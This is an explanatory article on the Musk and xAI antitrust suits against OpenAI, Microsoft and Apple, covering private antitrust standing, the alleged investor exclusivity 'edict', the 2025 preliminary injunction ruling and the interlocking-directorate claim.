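# Antitrust Lawsuits Between Frontier AI Developers

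## The two lawsuits and how a private antitrust claim works

US antitrust law forbids firms to combine against competition, and forbids a single firm to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting others out. Government agencies enforce it, but private parties, including a firm's competitors, can also sue. Elon Musk and his AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, have used this right twice against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The California case, *Musk v. Altman*, is before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland and also names Microsoft. The Texas case, *X Corp. v. Apple*, is before Judge Mark Pittman in Fort Worth and began as a suit against both Apple and OpenAI. As of July 2026, Musk appeared to be the only private litigant to have broadly challenged the big technology companies' AI alliances, according to *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity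 loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026).

### The parties and their quarrels

OpenAI incorporated as a nonprofit in December 2015, with Musk among its founders. He gave it more than $44 million, an undisputed amount, and left in February 2018, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). In March 2023 he started xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, under the name SpaceXAI. In February 2025, while asking the court to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company, Musk offered $97.375 billion for its assets on behalf of a group of buyers. He is therefore suing OpenAI as a former donor, a current rival and an unsuccessful bidder, which bears on the later question of how far to trust a competitor's complaint.

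Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. Musk's side says Microsoft also supplies OpenAI's computing power and holds an exclusive license to OpenAI's technology. Apple distributes ChatGPT by building it into Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its phones and other devices. X Corp., Musk's social media company, is xAI's co-plaintiff in Texas.

Musk filed the California case in August 2024 and amended the complaint that November to add xAI as a plaintiff and Microsoft as a defendant. The *Second Amended Complaint* (Toberoff and Parkkinen, 2025) lists 21 counts, eight of them under federal antitrust law and its California counterparts. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI and Microsoft already had or nearly had a monopoly in generative AI and made investors promise not to fund competitors such as xAI. They also allege that the two companies shared directors and had in effect merged.

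The Texas case followed on August 25, 2025. Two weeks earlier, according to Fortune (2025), Musk had accused Apple of favoring ChatGPT in its app store rankings and threatened to sue. The complaint went further, accusing Apple and OpenAI of conspiring to monopolize the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots by making ChatGPT the only chatbot inside Apple Intelligence. Claims Journal's *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs dropped their claims against Apple in September 2026 and said they would continue their case against OpenAI.

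Two other disputes between these parties are not antitrust claims and did not depend on harm to competition. Musk brought charitable-trust claims that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose, which a jury rejected in May 2026. xAI sued over alleged theft of trade secrets, and a judge dismissed the suit that June.

### Who may sue, and for what kind of harm

The Clayton Act of 1914 gives private parties the right to sue. Section 4, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, lets any person "injured in his business or property" by an antitrust violation sue in federal court within four years. Section 16, codified as *Injunctive relief for private parties; exception; costs* (2024), lets a private party seek a court order to prevent a threatened loss.

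Taken literally, section 4 would cover almost anyone who lost money, so courts have narrowed it. In the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, a plaintiff must allege unlawful conduct that caused the plaintiff an injury. The injury must flow from what makes the conduct unlawful and be of the type that the antitrust laws exist to prevent. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Musk himself did not meet these requirements on the investor claim. The court noted that he is not xAI and had offered no evidence of an antitrust harm of his own, so only xAI could pursue the claim.

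Lawyers call the last two requirements together antitrust injury. The leading decision is *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977). Brunswick, which made bowling equipment, took over bowling centers that had failed to pay for their equipment and kept them open. Nearby centers sued, arguing that the failing centers would otherwise have closed and left them more customers. The Supreme Court refused them damages because, although they may well have lost money, the loss came from continued competition.

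The same reasoning applies to AI companies. If investors turn xAI down because they think OpenAI has better models, xAI loses money but has no antitrust claim. It may have a claim if investors turn it down because its competitors agreed to cut it off from capital, since that loss comes from suppressed competition.

### Market, agreement, monopoly

Most claims also require a relevant market, the set of products and places within which buyers can switch. Without one, a court can't determine whether a firm has market power or what share of trade an arrangement closes off. *Brown Shoe v. United States* (1962) defines the market by which products buyers treat as reasonable substitutes. Economists often test a proposed market by imagining that a single seller controls every product in it and raises prices by, say, 5 percent. If enough buyers would leave to make the increase unprofitable, the market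 is too narrow, and they add the next-best substitute. The test is awkward to apply to chatbots that many people use for free, so economists have to consider a drop in quality instead.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 (15 U.S.C. § 1) prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Because nearly every contract restrains somebody, the Supreme Court interprets the section as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must first prove that there was an agreement. Two firms that independently do the same thing do not violate section 1, no matter how much they harm a third firm.

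If there is an agreement, courts judge whether it is reasonable in one of two ways. Under the per se rule, some agreements are illegal without any inquiry into their effect on the market, because they so rarely do any good. Price-fixing among competitors is the standard example. A group boycott, in which competitors agree to cut a rival off from suppliers, customers or funders, can also qualify. Courts judge all other agreements under the rule of reason, which the Supreme Court described in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018) as a series of steps that shift the burden of proof between the parties. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition in the relevant market. The defendant must then show that the agreement benefits competition. If it does, the plaintiff can try to show that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

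Which rule applies matters a great deal, because a case under the rule of reason requires expert economists, market data and years of work. The choice depends mostly on whether the agreement is horizontal, among competitors at the same level of trade, or vertical, between a firm and its supplier, distributor or funder. Vertical agreements nearly always fall under the rule of reason, so plaintiffs have an incentive to describe a deal as horizontal if they can.

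The Department of Justice's *Antitrust Statutes* summarizes the offenses under Section 2 (15 U.S.C. § 2) as monopolization, attempted monopolization and conspiracy to monopolize, of which only the last needs a second party. Being big is legal. To prove monopolization under *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the plaintiff must show that the firm has monopoly power in a relevant market and got or kept it by something other than a better product, business skill or luck. For an attempt, *Spectrum Sports v. McQuillan* (1993) requires anticompetitive conduct, a specific intent to monopolize and a dangerous probability of success. The market share that makes a monopoly is not fully settled. Judge Learned Hand's rule of thumb, from the 1945 *Alcoa* case, was that 90 percent is enough, 60 or 64 percent is doubtful and 33 percent is certainly too little.

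The California plaintiffs add three provisions of the Clayton Act:

- Section 3 (15 U.S.C. § 14) bars exclusive dealing: selling goods on condition that the buyer not deal in a competitor's, where that may substantially lessen competition.
- Section 7 (15 U.S.C. § 18) bars mergers and purchases of stock or assets that may have the same effect, as vLex's *A Primer On Antitrust Law Fundamentals* puts it.
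- Section 8 (15 U.S.C. § 19) bars interlocking directorates, in which one person serves as director or officer of two competing corporations above a certain size.

Section 3 refers only to goods and "other commodities", so a plaintiff who invokes it over services or investment money must also persuade the court that it covers them.

### What a winning plaintiff gets

A plaintiff who proves damages under section 4 recovers three times the amount, plus a reasonable attorney's fee. A defendant who wins gets no fee award under the statute. Each conspirator is liable for the whole sum, and since *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), one who pays cannot make the others contribute. These rules encourage plaintiffs to sue, and the risk of losing puts real pressure on defendants to settle.

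An injunction under section 16 can matter more to a young company than damages that arrive years later. A company can seek one before it has suffered a loss, but the Supreme Court held in *Cargill v. Monfort of Colorado* (1986) that the threatened loss must still be an antitrust injury.

### Where a claim can fail

News reports of these cases often don't distinguish between the stages of a lawsuit, and their headlines can make a ruling at one stage seem much more important than it is.

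A plaintiff usually first has to survive a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they add up to a plausible claim. This standard comes from an antitrust case, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which telephone customers inferred a conspiracy because regional phone companies stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court required facts that pointed to an agreement. Surviving the motion lets a plaintiff demand documents and testimony, but the claim still has to be proved. A plaintiff who loses can often amend the complaint and try again.

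xAI's trade-secret suit shows how this goes. xAI alleged in September 2025 that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code related to Grok, to new jobs at OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco dismissed a first version in February 2026 and an amended one on June 15, the second time with prejudice, meaning that xAI may not refile it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) carries a summary according to which xAI "failed to prove" its case. But proof never came into it. As Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* has it, xAI failed to plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information.

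A plaintiff can ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops the conduct before trial. *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) requires the plaintiff to show that it is likely to succeed on the merits, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order is in the public interest. The Ninth Circuit also lets a strong showing on one condition offset a weaker showing on another. The court considers evidence at this stage, but the record is thin and the parties have had little chance to question each other's witnesses. A refusal therefore means that the plaintiff has not shown enough yet. When the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused xAI's request in March 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers expressly took no position on the ultimate facts of the investor claim. The same order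 also granted parts of the defendants' motion to dismiss, including the part challenging Musk's own standing, and those were rulings on the claims themselves.

Summary judgment comes after both sides have exchanged evidence. If there is no real dispute of fact for a jury to resolve, the judge decides the claim without a trial. Under *Matsushita v. Zenith Radio* (1986), the plaintiff's evidence in an antitrust conspiracy case must tend to rule out the possibility that the defendants acted independently. In that case, American television makers lost to their Japanese rivals after more than a decade of litigation. A defendant who wins summary judgment has won the claim, subject to appeal. If the judge denies the motion, it means only that a jury could reasonably decide for either side.

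At trial the plaintiff has to show that its version of the facts is more likely true than not, and the verdict settles only the claims that the jury heard. In California, Judge Gonzalez Rogers thought the full case was unlikely to be ready before 2027 or 2028 and offered to try the charity claim early. That first phase led to the May 2026 verdict. The antitrust claims were still undecided, although Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, described the verdict as the end of the legal battle. In July Musk won an order that could lead to a hearing on those claims, but Swift and Wilts doubted they would succeed, given the judge's skepticism.

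Parties can also settle at any point, in which case the court does not rule on the settled claims. The claims against Apple ended this way. The terms are confidential, and Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports that the Texas court would not show them even to OpenAI.

### Should rivals be suing at all?

*Brunswick* shows why courts are wary of antitrust suits by competitors. A cheaper or better product hurts a rival as surely as a conspiracy does, and the rival has every incentive to describe legitimate competition as a conspiracy. The legal scholar Frank Easterbrook argued in *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984) that a rival's interests often run opposite to the consumer's, since the rival gains when prices in its market go up. The prospect of triple damages adds to the incentive to sue, and even a weak suit can burden a competitor with legal costs and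 force it to hand over internal documents. For these reasons, judges still repeat the line from *Brown Shoe* that the law protects "competition, not competitors".

The argument for letting rivals sue is that often nobody else will. Rivals know the industry, notice when a supplier or investor suddenly stops returning calls, and are hurt by an exclusionary scheme long before customers see higher prices. The telephone company MCI sued AT&T in March 1974, eight months before the Justice Department filed the case that eventually broke AT&T up. Customers are a poor substitute because each has little at stake, and *Illinois Brick v. Illinois* (1977) bars most who bought through a middleman from recovering federal damages. Some ChatGPT users did sue Microsoft, claiming that it had undermined OpenAI by forcing OpenAI to use only Microsoft's cloud computing. A California judge threw out their antitrust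 claim but let other parts of the suit continue, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

The suspicion seems to fit some kinds of claim much better than others. Low prices that hurt a rival usually help the public. But when a firm complains that rivals have cut it off from money or customers, its interest may well match the public's, because buyers lose a choice if it goes under. Musk's claims are mostly of this second kind. In *Cargill*, the government asked the Supreme Court for a flat rule barring competitors from challenging a merger for fear of predatory pricing, and the Court refused. A plaintiff's motive is also not an element of the claim, so Musk's bid for OpenAI would not defeat a proven boycott, though it may affect how a judge or jury views xAI.

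## The claim that OpenAI told investors not to fund its rivals

In early October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. xAI says that OpenAI let investors into that funding round only if they promised not to fund its competitors. The parties call this the "fund no competitors" edict. Developing a leading AI model costs billions of dollars before it earns much, so a company that loses access to the main investors may never be able to compete.

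### The allegation

The Financial Times reported on October 3, 2024 that OpenAI had asked investors to avoid backing rivals such as xAI and Anthropic. Three people with knowledge of the talks said that OpenAI had made clear it expected exclusivity. It could make this demand because investors were offering more money than it wanted to take. One source said investors couldn't commit to competitors because OpenAI wanted them to be involved "in a meaningful way in the business".

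Toberoff and Parkkinen, the lawyers for Musk and xAI, quote this article in their complaint but allege more than the newspaper reported. They say Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the promise a condition of investing at all, and did so "in concert with and at the urging of" the other defendants, including Microsoft. They plead this "on information and belief", which means their clients believe it but do not know it first-hand.

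xAI says that it competes with OpenAI for the same investors and that some of them turned it down because of the promise. It adds that consumers end up with fewer products to choose from when a developer can't raise capital. That last step is important, because without harm to competition xAI's loss would not be an antitrust injury.

### Who would have to agree with whom

xAI calls the edict a group boycott because a boycott can fall under the per se rule, which would spare it from having to prove the edict's effect on the market. In the classic form, the competitors organize the boycott themselves. The Ninth Circuit described its hallmark in *PLS.com v. National Association of Realtors* (2022) as an effort by competitors to "barricade themselves from competition at their own level".

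In a hub-and-spoke boycott, a dominant firm (the hub) pressures firms at a different level of trade (the spokes) to stop dealing with its rival. The per se rule applies only if the spokes also agreed with one another. In *Honey Bum v. Fashion Nova* (2023), a small clothing retailer accused a larger one of pressing vendors not to supply it. The small retailer lost because it could not show that the vendors had agreed among themselves.

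Both forms therefore require a horizontal agreement, meaning one among competitors. An agreement between a company and its supplier or funder may have a good business reason, and other suppliers and funders remain free to deal with the excluded rival. An agreement among competitors removes some of that freedom, and courts are much more willing to find it illegal without studying the market.

In xAI's case there are three possible sets of agreements:

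- **OpenAI with Microsoft.** Both sell AI chatbots, so an agreement between them to starve xAI of capital could be a classic boycott. The investors would not need to have agreed with one another.
- **The investors with one another.** If they accepted OpenAI's condition on the understanding that the others would too, this would be a hub-and-spoke boycott with OpenAI as the hub.
- **OpenAI with each investor separately.** These agreements are vertical, however many there are. The rule of reason applies, and xAI would have to show substantial foreclosure, meaning that the promises closed off a large share of the available capital.

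The Financial Times described only the separate agreements. To support its claim of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, xAI can at least show that the two compete, because Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2024 listed OpenAI as a competitor for the first time. But Microsoft was also a major investor in OpenAI, and could have welcomed the edict without taking part in it. The plaintiffs also allege that the two companies have in effect merged, which is hard to reconcile with a boycott claim. Under *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other, because they are one firm. Plaintiffs may argue inconsistent theories in the alternative, but the boycott claim gets weaker as OpenAI and Microsoft look more like one company.

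An agreement among the investors seems even harder to prove. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), toy makers restricted their sales to warehouse clubs at the retailer's request. Each was giving up business and wanted to know that its competitors would do the same, so it was implausible that they had acted independently. An investor in OpenAI's round wanted the shares, which was a good reason to accept the condition regardless of what the other investors did. Even if every investor accepted, that would be weak evidence that they had agreed with one another.

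### What the federal agencies said

The US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission filed the *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* on January 10, 2025, before the injunction hearing. Part III deals with group boycotts. The agencies took no position on the facts or on whether the judge should grant the motion.

The two sides disagreed over whether the alleged edict was horizontal or vertical. The agencies replied that a partly vertical boycott can still be illegal per se if it also involves a horizontal agreement, either among the firms that started it or among those they pressured. They cited the e-books case against Apple, in which Apple organized a price-fixing conspiracy among book publishers even though it did not compete with them.

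They also said that the judge would be wrong to require a formal agreement. A court can infer a tacit one if a firm invites others to join a boycott and they act as if they had accepted. This idea goes back to *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), in which a cinema chain sent its demands to film distributors in a letter that named all of them as recipients, so each knew what the chain had asked of the others. xAI would need something comparable, such as proof that investors knew what OpenAI had demanded of the others and counted on them to comply.

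The agencies also said it is no defense that the victim is small or can get some of what it needs elsewhere, so xAI's success in raising money from other investors would not by itself defeat a boycott claim. These points help xAI's legal argument, but it still has to prove that competitors agreed with one another.

### The ruling of March 4, 2025

Musk and xAI asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to stop OpenAI and Microsoft from making or enforcing agreements not to invest in competitors while the case went on. This was one of four requests, which the judge called "pretty broad" at a February hearing, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Fortune (2025) reported that she said Musk's case was "nothing like" Epic Games' suit against Apple, in which she had last granted a preliminary injunction, in 2020.

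To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff must usually show, among other things, that it will probably win. The Ninth Circuit also accepts "serious questions" about the merits if the balance of hardships tips sharply in the plaintiff's favor, but the plaintiff must still show that irreparable harm is likely and that the injunction is in the public interest.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied the request. The judge removed Musk from the claim, observing that if he could sue over xAI's losses, that would naturally imply that he and the company were legally the same. His lawyer confirmed that he was not arguing this.

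xAI's main evidence was three news articles, from the Financial Times, Reuters and The Wall Street Journal. The articles were hearsay: second-hand statements that xAI offered as proof of what they described. A judge may consider hearsay at this stage, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers gave the articles little weight.

xAI had also filed sworn declarations, but only with its reply brief, when the defendants could no longer respond, and the judge disregarded them. Most of this evidence referred to "common knowledge" among OpenAI's investors. She pointed out that if the edict was common knowledge, xAI could have filed the evidence on time. This was also the evidence that came closest to an agreement among the investors, since it suggested that each knew the others faced the same condition. But knowing about a condition is not the same as agreeing with other investors to honor it.

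The most specific declaration came from xAI's chief financial officer. He said that one institutional investor had told him about the edict, and that a venture capital investor who had backed OpenAI had refused to invest in xAI because of it. This was hearsay too, as neither investor had made a sworn statement. The judge noted that "despite Musk's influence" xAI admitted it could not produce a declaration from any investor. That was a serious problem for the motion, but it is weak evidence about whether the edict existed, because an investor that owns OpenAI shares, or hopes to buy more, has an obvious reason not to volunteer as a witness against the company.

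The judge found that xAI had neither alleged nor offered evidence that OpenAI and Microsoft had actually agreed to collude. The articles mentioned Microsoft only in passing, as an investor. xAI argued in the alternative that the edict was illegal under the rule of reason, because it cut xAI off from something it needed to compete, came from a dominant firm and had no plausible justification. The judge wrote that the plaintiffs had "woefully failed" to support those elements with evidence.

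xAI's claim of irreparable harm rested on one investor's decision. OpenAI answered that xAI had raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors, and xAI did not deny it. xAI argued that an early lead in AI reinforces itself, so that the harm could not be undone later, but its only evidence was a remark by Microsoft's chief executive about OpenAI's "two-year lead".

The judge could cite the $11 billion without contradicting the agencies' statement. Other funding does not excuse a boycott, but it does suggest that xAI could survive until trial without an emergency order. The figure would be more useful if she had separated the money xAI raised before October 2024 from what it raised afterwards, since only the later money could show whether the edict had any effect.

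She also called it "debatable" who would win on the merits. That sounds close to a serious question, but it would not have been enough to win the motion, because xAI had to show irreparable harm under either version of the test.

### Altman's account

At the hearing, xAI urged OpenAI to provide a sworn statement from Altman, and he made one within days, as Foretek (2025) reported on February 6 in *Sam Altman Calls Musk's Claim Of Ban On Rivals 'False'*. Altman swore that he had not told any investor in the October 2024 round that they could invest in OpenAI only if they did not invest in its competitors, and that to his knowledge nobody else at OpenAI had either. OpenAI had told certain investors, who were to receive ongoing access to confidential information, that it would have to end that access if they made "non-passive investments" in competitors. He said he understood this to be standard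 in the industry.

A passive investor usually puts in money without taking a board seat or a management role. On Altman's account, an OpenAI investor could buy a passive stake in xAI and keep its access to OpenAI's information, but would lose that access if it took an active role there. On xAI's account, the investor would not have got into the round in either case.

OpenAI's lawyers argued that experienced investors are more useful to a young company if they can see its confidential plans, and that an investor closely involved with a competitor could misuse those plans. This concern seems reasonable, and it is also a concern in antitrust law. xAI itself complains elsewhere in the lawsuit that OpenAI and Microsoft exchange sensitive information, and an investor who advised both OpenAI and xAI could pass on the same kind of information. The Financial Times' source also linked exclusivity to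 being closely involved in the business, which partly supports Altman's version.

But the justification covers only a rule as narrow as the one Altman described. It does not justify requiring an investor who receives no confidential information to avoid xAI, or making a place in the round depend on a promise. Even the narrow rule could keep money from rivals if large investors valued the information too much to risk losing it. Under the rule of reason, a court would then ask whether something less restrictive, such as a confidentiality agreement, would have protected OpenAI just as well.

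### What evidence could settle it

The term sheets and side letters from the October 2024 round should show what OpenAI demanded. Investors could testify about how they understood it and what they did as a result.

| Question | Would suggest a rule to protect information | Would suggest a boycott |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to accept the condition? | Only investors with access to confidential information | All investors |
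| What would break it? | An active role in a competitor | Any investment in a competitor |
| What was the penalty? | Loss of access to information | No place in the round |
| Why did investors turn xAI down? | Their own view of its prospects | A promise to OpenAI, made on the understanding that others would do the same |
| What did Microsoft do? | Nothing, or it learned of the condition as an investor | It agreed with OpenAI to keep money from rivals |

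Harsh terms could show that OpenAI demanded more than it needed to protect its secrets, but they would not be enough to make this a per se case. xAI would still have to prove that Microsoft or the investors joined a horizontal agreement.

The May 2025 complaint adds no such evidence. The judge had limited which claims the plaintiffs could amend, so Toberoff and Parkkinen carried the investor allegation over from November 2024 essentially unchanged. xAI now brings the claim alone, against OpenAI and Microsoft. xAI calls the condition illegal per se "whether characterized as a group boycott or otherwise", but it would need to show a horizontal agreement whatever the label. As a fallback, it asks for a "quick look", a shortened form of the rule of reason for obviously harmful restraints. The plaintiffs reserved the right to update the complaint with new evidence before the later phase of the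 case.

Before the 2026 trial, *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) published text messages from October 2022, when OpenAI's leaders were discussing an early investor's decision to start a rival AI company. Altman wrote that OpenAI now had "the leverage to ask for a soft promise" from new investors not to invest in competitors. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, planned to ask Patrick Collison, head of the payments company Stripe, whether he would buy shares "under the condition of not investing in AGI/big model competitors".

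These messages help xAI, because both men were discussing a condition on investing, and neither mentioned confidential information. They make it more believable that OpenAI asked for the same thing two years later. But they don't contradict Altman's declaration, which covers only the October 2024 round. They also don't show that Microsoft or the investors agreed with one another, so they are evidence of vertical agreements at most.

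The jury did not have to decide what OpenAI had asked of investors in 2024. The claims at trial included breach of charitable trust, fraud and unjust enrichment, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Musk's lawyers repeatedly returned to a term sheet, but the Daily Journal describes it as the one OpenAI's founders sent to potential investors when they first created a for-profit company.

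## The claims about shared directors and the OpenAI-Microsoft alliance

The judge refused xAI's request over the investor promises partly because xAI had no evidence that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to deprive it of capital. A plaintiff does not have to prove an agreement under Section 8 of the Clayton Act, which bans interlocking directorates, because the overlap itself is the violation.

xAI says two people linked OpenAI's board to Microsoft. Reid Hoffman was a director of both companies, and Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft executive, held a non-voting seat on OpenAI's board. xAI asked the judge to bar any such overlap while the case went on, and to stop the companies from using information they had wrongly gained through it.

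### What section 8 bans

Section 8 bars anyone from being a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time if an agreement between them to stop competing would violate the antitrust laws. The plaintiff need not prove that the overlap raised prices or caused other harm. In *TRW v. FTC* (1981), the Ninth Circuit explained that Congress wanted to "nip in the bud" antitrust violations by removing the opportunity for them. A shared director hears both companies' plans and can pass them on in a conversation that leaves no record, so a law that required proof of harm would stop few violations.

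The government can often end an interlock without a trial. The US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission told the court in January 2025 that the government had unwound or prevented interlocks involving at least two dozen companies in the previous few years. In December 2024, under Justice Department scrutiny, the Chinese technology company Tencent removed two directors from the board of Epic Games and gave up its unilateral right to appoint directors or observers there.

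The law exempts small companies and small overlaps. At the 2024 thresholds, which the judge used, it covers only corporations with more than $48,559,000 in capital, surplus and undivided profits. It also does not apply if any of these is true:

- Either company's competing sales are below $4,855,900.
- Either company's competing sales are below 2 percent of its total sales.
- Each company's competing sales are below 4 percent of its own total sales.

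The 2 percent exception could matter a great deal here, because 2 percent of Microsoft's sales is a very large sum. The statute counts sales in the company's last completed fiscal year, and Microsoft's year ends in June. Microsoft's reported revenue gives these lines:

| Period of the alleged interlock | Microsoft's last completed fiscal year | Revenue | 2 percent of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman's last months, to March 2023 | Year to June 2022 | $198.3 billion | $3.97 billion |
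| Templeton, November 2023 to June 2024 | Year to June 2023 | $211.9 billion | $4.24 billion |
| Templeton's last days, July 2024 | Year to June 2024 | $245.1 billion | $4.90 billion |

This is only an illustration, because the judge never reached the question. The answer would depend on which sales count as competing. The plaintiffs name Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT as the competing products. Microsoft had no Copilot chatbot in the year to June 2022 and did not put the office version on general sale until November 2023, so Copilot sales alone were probably far below the threshold for most of this period.

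Microsoft's search and news advertising, by contrast, brought in about $12 billion in the year to June 2023, and its 2024 annual report named OpenAI as a competitor in that business too. If all those sales count as competing sales, the exception does not apply. But if ChatGPT competes with search engines, it also competes with Google, and the nearly 70 percent market share that xAI alleges elsewhere in the complaint would shrink. Toberoff and Parkkinen plead only "on information and belief" that the companies' competing sales were large enough to fall outside the exception.

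### Hoffman and Templeton

Hoffman co-founded LinkedIn and was a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he served on OpenAI's board from March 2018 to March 2023 and on Microsoft's board from 2017. The agencies, citing the plaintiffs' complaint, say he served on both boards from March 2017. He joined Microsoft's board that month, so the plaintiffs may have used that date for both. By either account, he sat on both boards for at least five years, until March 2023.

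Hoffman was a full director of both companies, so the only real dispute is whether they competed. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft released its own chatbot in February 2023, about a month before he left OpenAI's board. If a director was eligible when elected and a later change creates an illegal interlock, Section 8 gives the director one year to step down. If competition began with the chatbots, Hoffman left well within that year. xAI would need to show that the companies competed earlier, perhaps because OpenAI was already selling access to its language models while Microsoft sold AI services through its cloud. The plaintiffs also say that his position at Greylock created another interlock.

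Both companies had chatbots when Templeton took her seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023, but section 8 refers to directors and officers, and she had no vote. She was a vice president in Microsoft's technology and research division, but it is also unclear whether that made her an officer under the statute, which defines an officer as someone the board elects or chooses. To address this, the plaintiffs call her the agent of Microsoft's chief technology officer, and call him the agent of the chief executive, Satya Nadella, who is a director.

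The agencies offered a simpler theory based on *TRW*, which held that companies as well as individuals can violate section 8. Under this theory, if Microsoft sent Templeton to act for it on OpenAI's board, Microsoft itself served there through her, and her rank does not matter. The agencies added that a company cannot escape the law by calling its representative an observer. They said an observer may count as a director "in certain circumstances", but did not say whether Templeton did.

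This reading fits the purpose of the law, since an observer can learn as much as a director, but it fits the wording less well because an observer cannot vote. The agencies relied partly on two New York trial court decisions, which do not bind a judge in California. It would also matter which papers Templeton received, whether she left the room when the board discussed products that competed with Microsoft's, and what she reported back.

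### Why the judge dismissed the claim

OpenAI and Microsoft argued that the claim was moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute, because Hoffman and Templeton had both left OpenAI's board. The agencies disagreed. A defendant who stops illegal conduct could resume it after the lawsuit ends, so a court will usually let the case continue unless the defendant proves that the conduct will not recur.

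In *TRW*, the shared director had resigned, decided not to stand for reelection and sworn to avoid such positions in future, but the Ninth Circuit held that the case was not moot. The court asked whether the defendant might violate section 8 in any way, not only whether the same interlock might return. The agencies also pointed out that a company can keep using a competitor's secrets after the person who brought them has left.

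Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled for the defendants on standing rather than mootness. To have standing, a plaintiff has to prove that there was a live dispute when it sued. If there was, a defendant who argues mootness has to prove that the dispute has since ended. The judge wrote that "There was no claim to moot," because Templeton had left OpenAI's board in July 2024, before the plaintiffs brought the claim. Musk's first complaint, filed in August, did not mention section 8, and the plaintiffs added the claim only in November.

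xAI cited two precedents. In *United States v. W. T. Grant* (1953), the director resigned after the government had sued, so that case was different. *TRW* was closer, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed its complaint after the director resigned. The judge decided that she could not follow *TRW* on this point without contradicting two later Supreme Court decisions, *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998) and *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000). Under those decisions, a plaintiff who wants an order about future conduct must show a present or threatened injury when it sues.

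xAI could have met that test with evidence that a new interlock was imminent. It submitted articles and interviews in which Hoffman suggested he was unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board, and argued that antitrust regulators' suspicions had prompted the resignation. The judge found this insufficient. She denied the injunction and dismissed the section 8 count.

Her reasoning about whether a new interlock was likely is convincing. But she did not discuss the agencies' point about secrets a company retains, although xAI had asked for an order against using them. The count as pleaded in May 2025 also seeks triple damages, and a claim for past losses does not depend on whether the conduct will happen again. Even so, xAI would have had trouble tracing its losses to anything Hoffman or Templeton passed on, especially since Microsoft already had a license to OpenAI's technology.

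The ruling may also do less damage to government enforcement than the agencies feared. The FTC brought *TRW* in its own administrative tribunal, where federal court standing rules do not apply.

The plaintiffs listed the section 8 claim again in their May 2025 complaint, but repeating a dismissed claim does not by itself revive it. The agencies had suggested using California's Unfair Competition Law instead. Courts interpreting that law look to the FTC Act, which reaches conduct that violates the spirit of antitrust law but not its letter. In *Kraftco* (1977), the FTC decided it could use that act against some interlocks that section 8 does not cover. A court could therefore find Templeton's observer seat unfair even if an observer is not a director.

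Musk and xAI do have an unfair competition claim against all the defendants, including Hoffman and Templeton. They could win an injunction or the return of money on that claim, but not damages. An injunction would raise the same standing problem.

### The other counts

The shared directors are one part of a broader attack on the alliance. These are the antitrust counts and the related unfair competition count in the May 2025 complaint:

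| Count | Law | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Sherman Act, section 1 | OpenAI and Microsoft restrained trade through the investor promises, exclusive deals, below-cost prices, shared directors and a de facto merger |
| 9 | Sherman Act, section 2 | By the same conduct they monopolized generative AI, or attempted or conspired to |
| 10 | California's Cartwright Act, section 16720 | By the same conduct they formed an illegal "trust" to limit competition and influence prices |
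| 11 | California's Unfair Practices Act | They sold computing power and AI below cost, and gave each other secret discounts, to injure competitors |
| 12 and 13 | Clayton Act, section 3, and Cartwright Act, section 16727 | Each supplied the other on condition that it not deal with the supplier's competitors |
| 14 | Clayton Act, section 7 | They acquired each other's stock or assets in ways that may substantially lessen competition |
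| 15 | Clayton Act, section 8 | Hoffman, Templeton and possibly others created interlocking directorates |
| 16 | California's Unfair Competition Law | All of the above was unfair or unlawful, along with other alleged violations |

The plaintiffs' most far-reaching claim is that the two companies have in effect merged. They write that "Microsoft is now OpenAI, and OpenAI, Microsoft", and cite Microsoft's $13.75 billion investment, its rights to OpenAI's technology and its part in restoring Altman after the board dismissed him in November 2023. They also say the companies never notified the government of these deals, as the law requires for large acquisitions.

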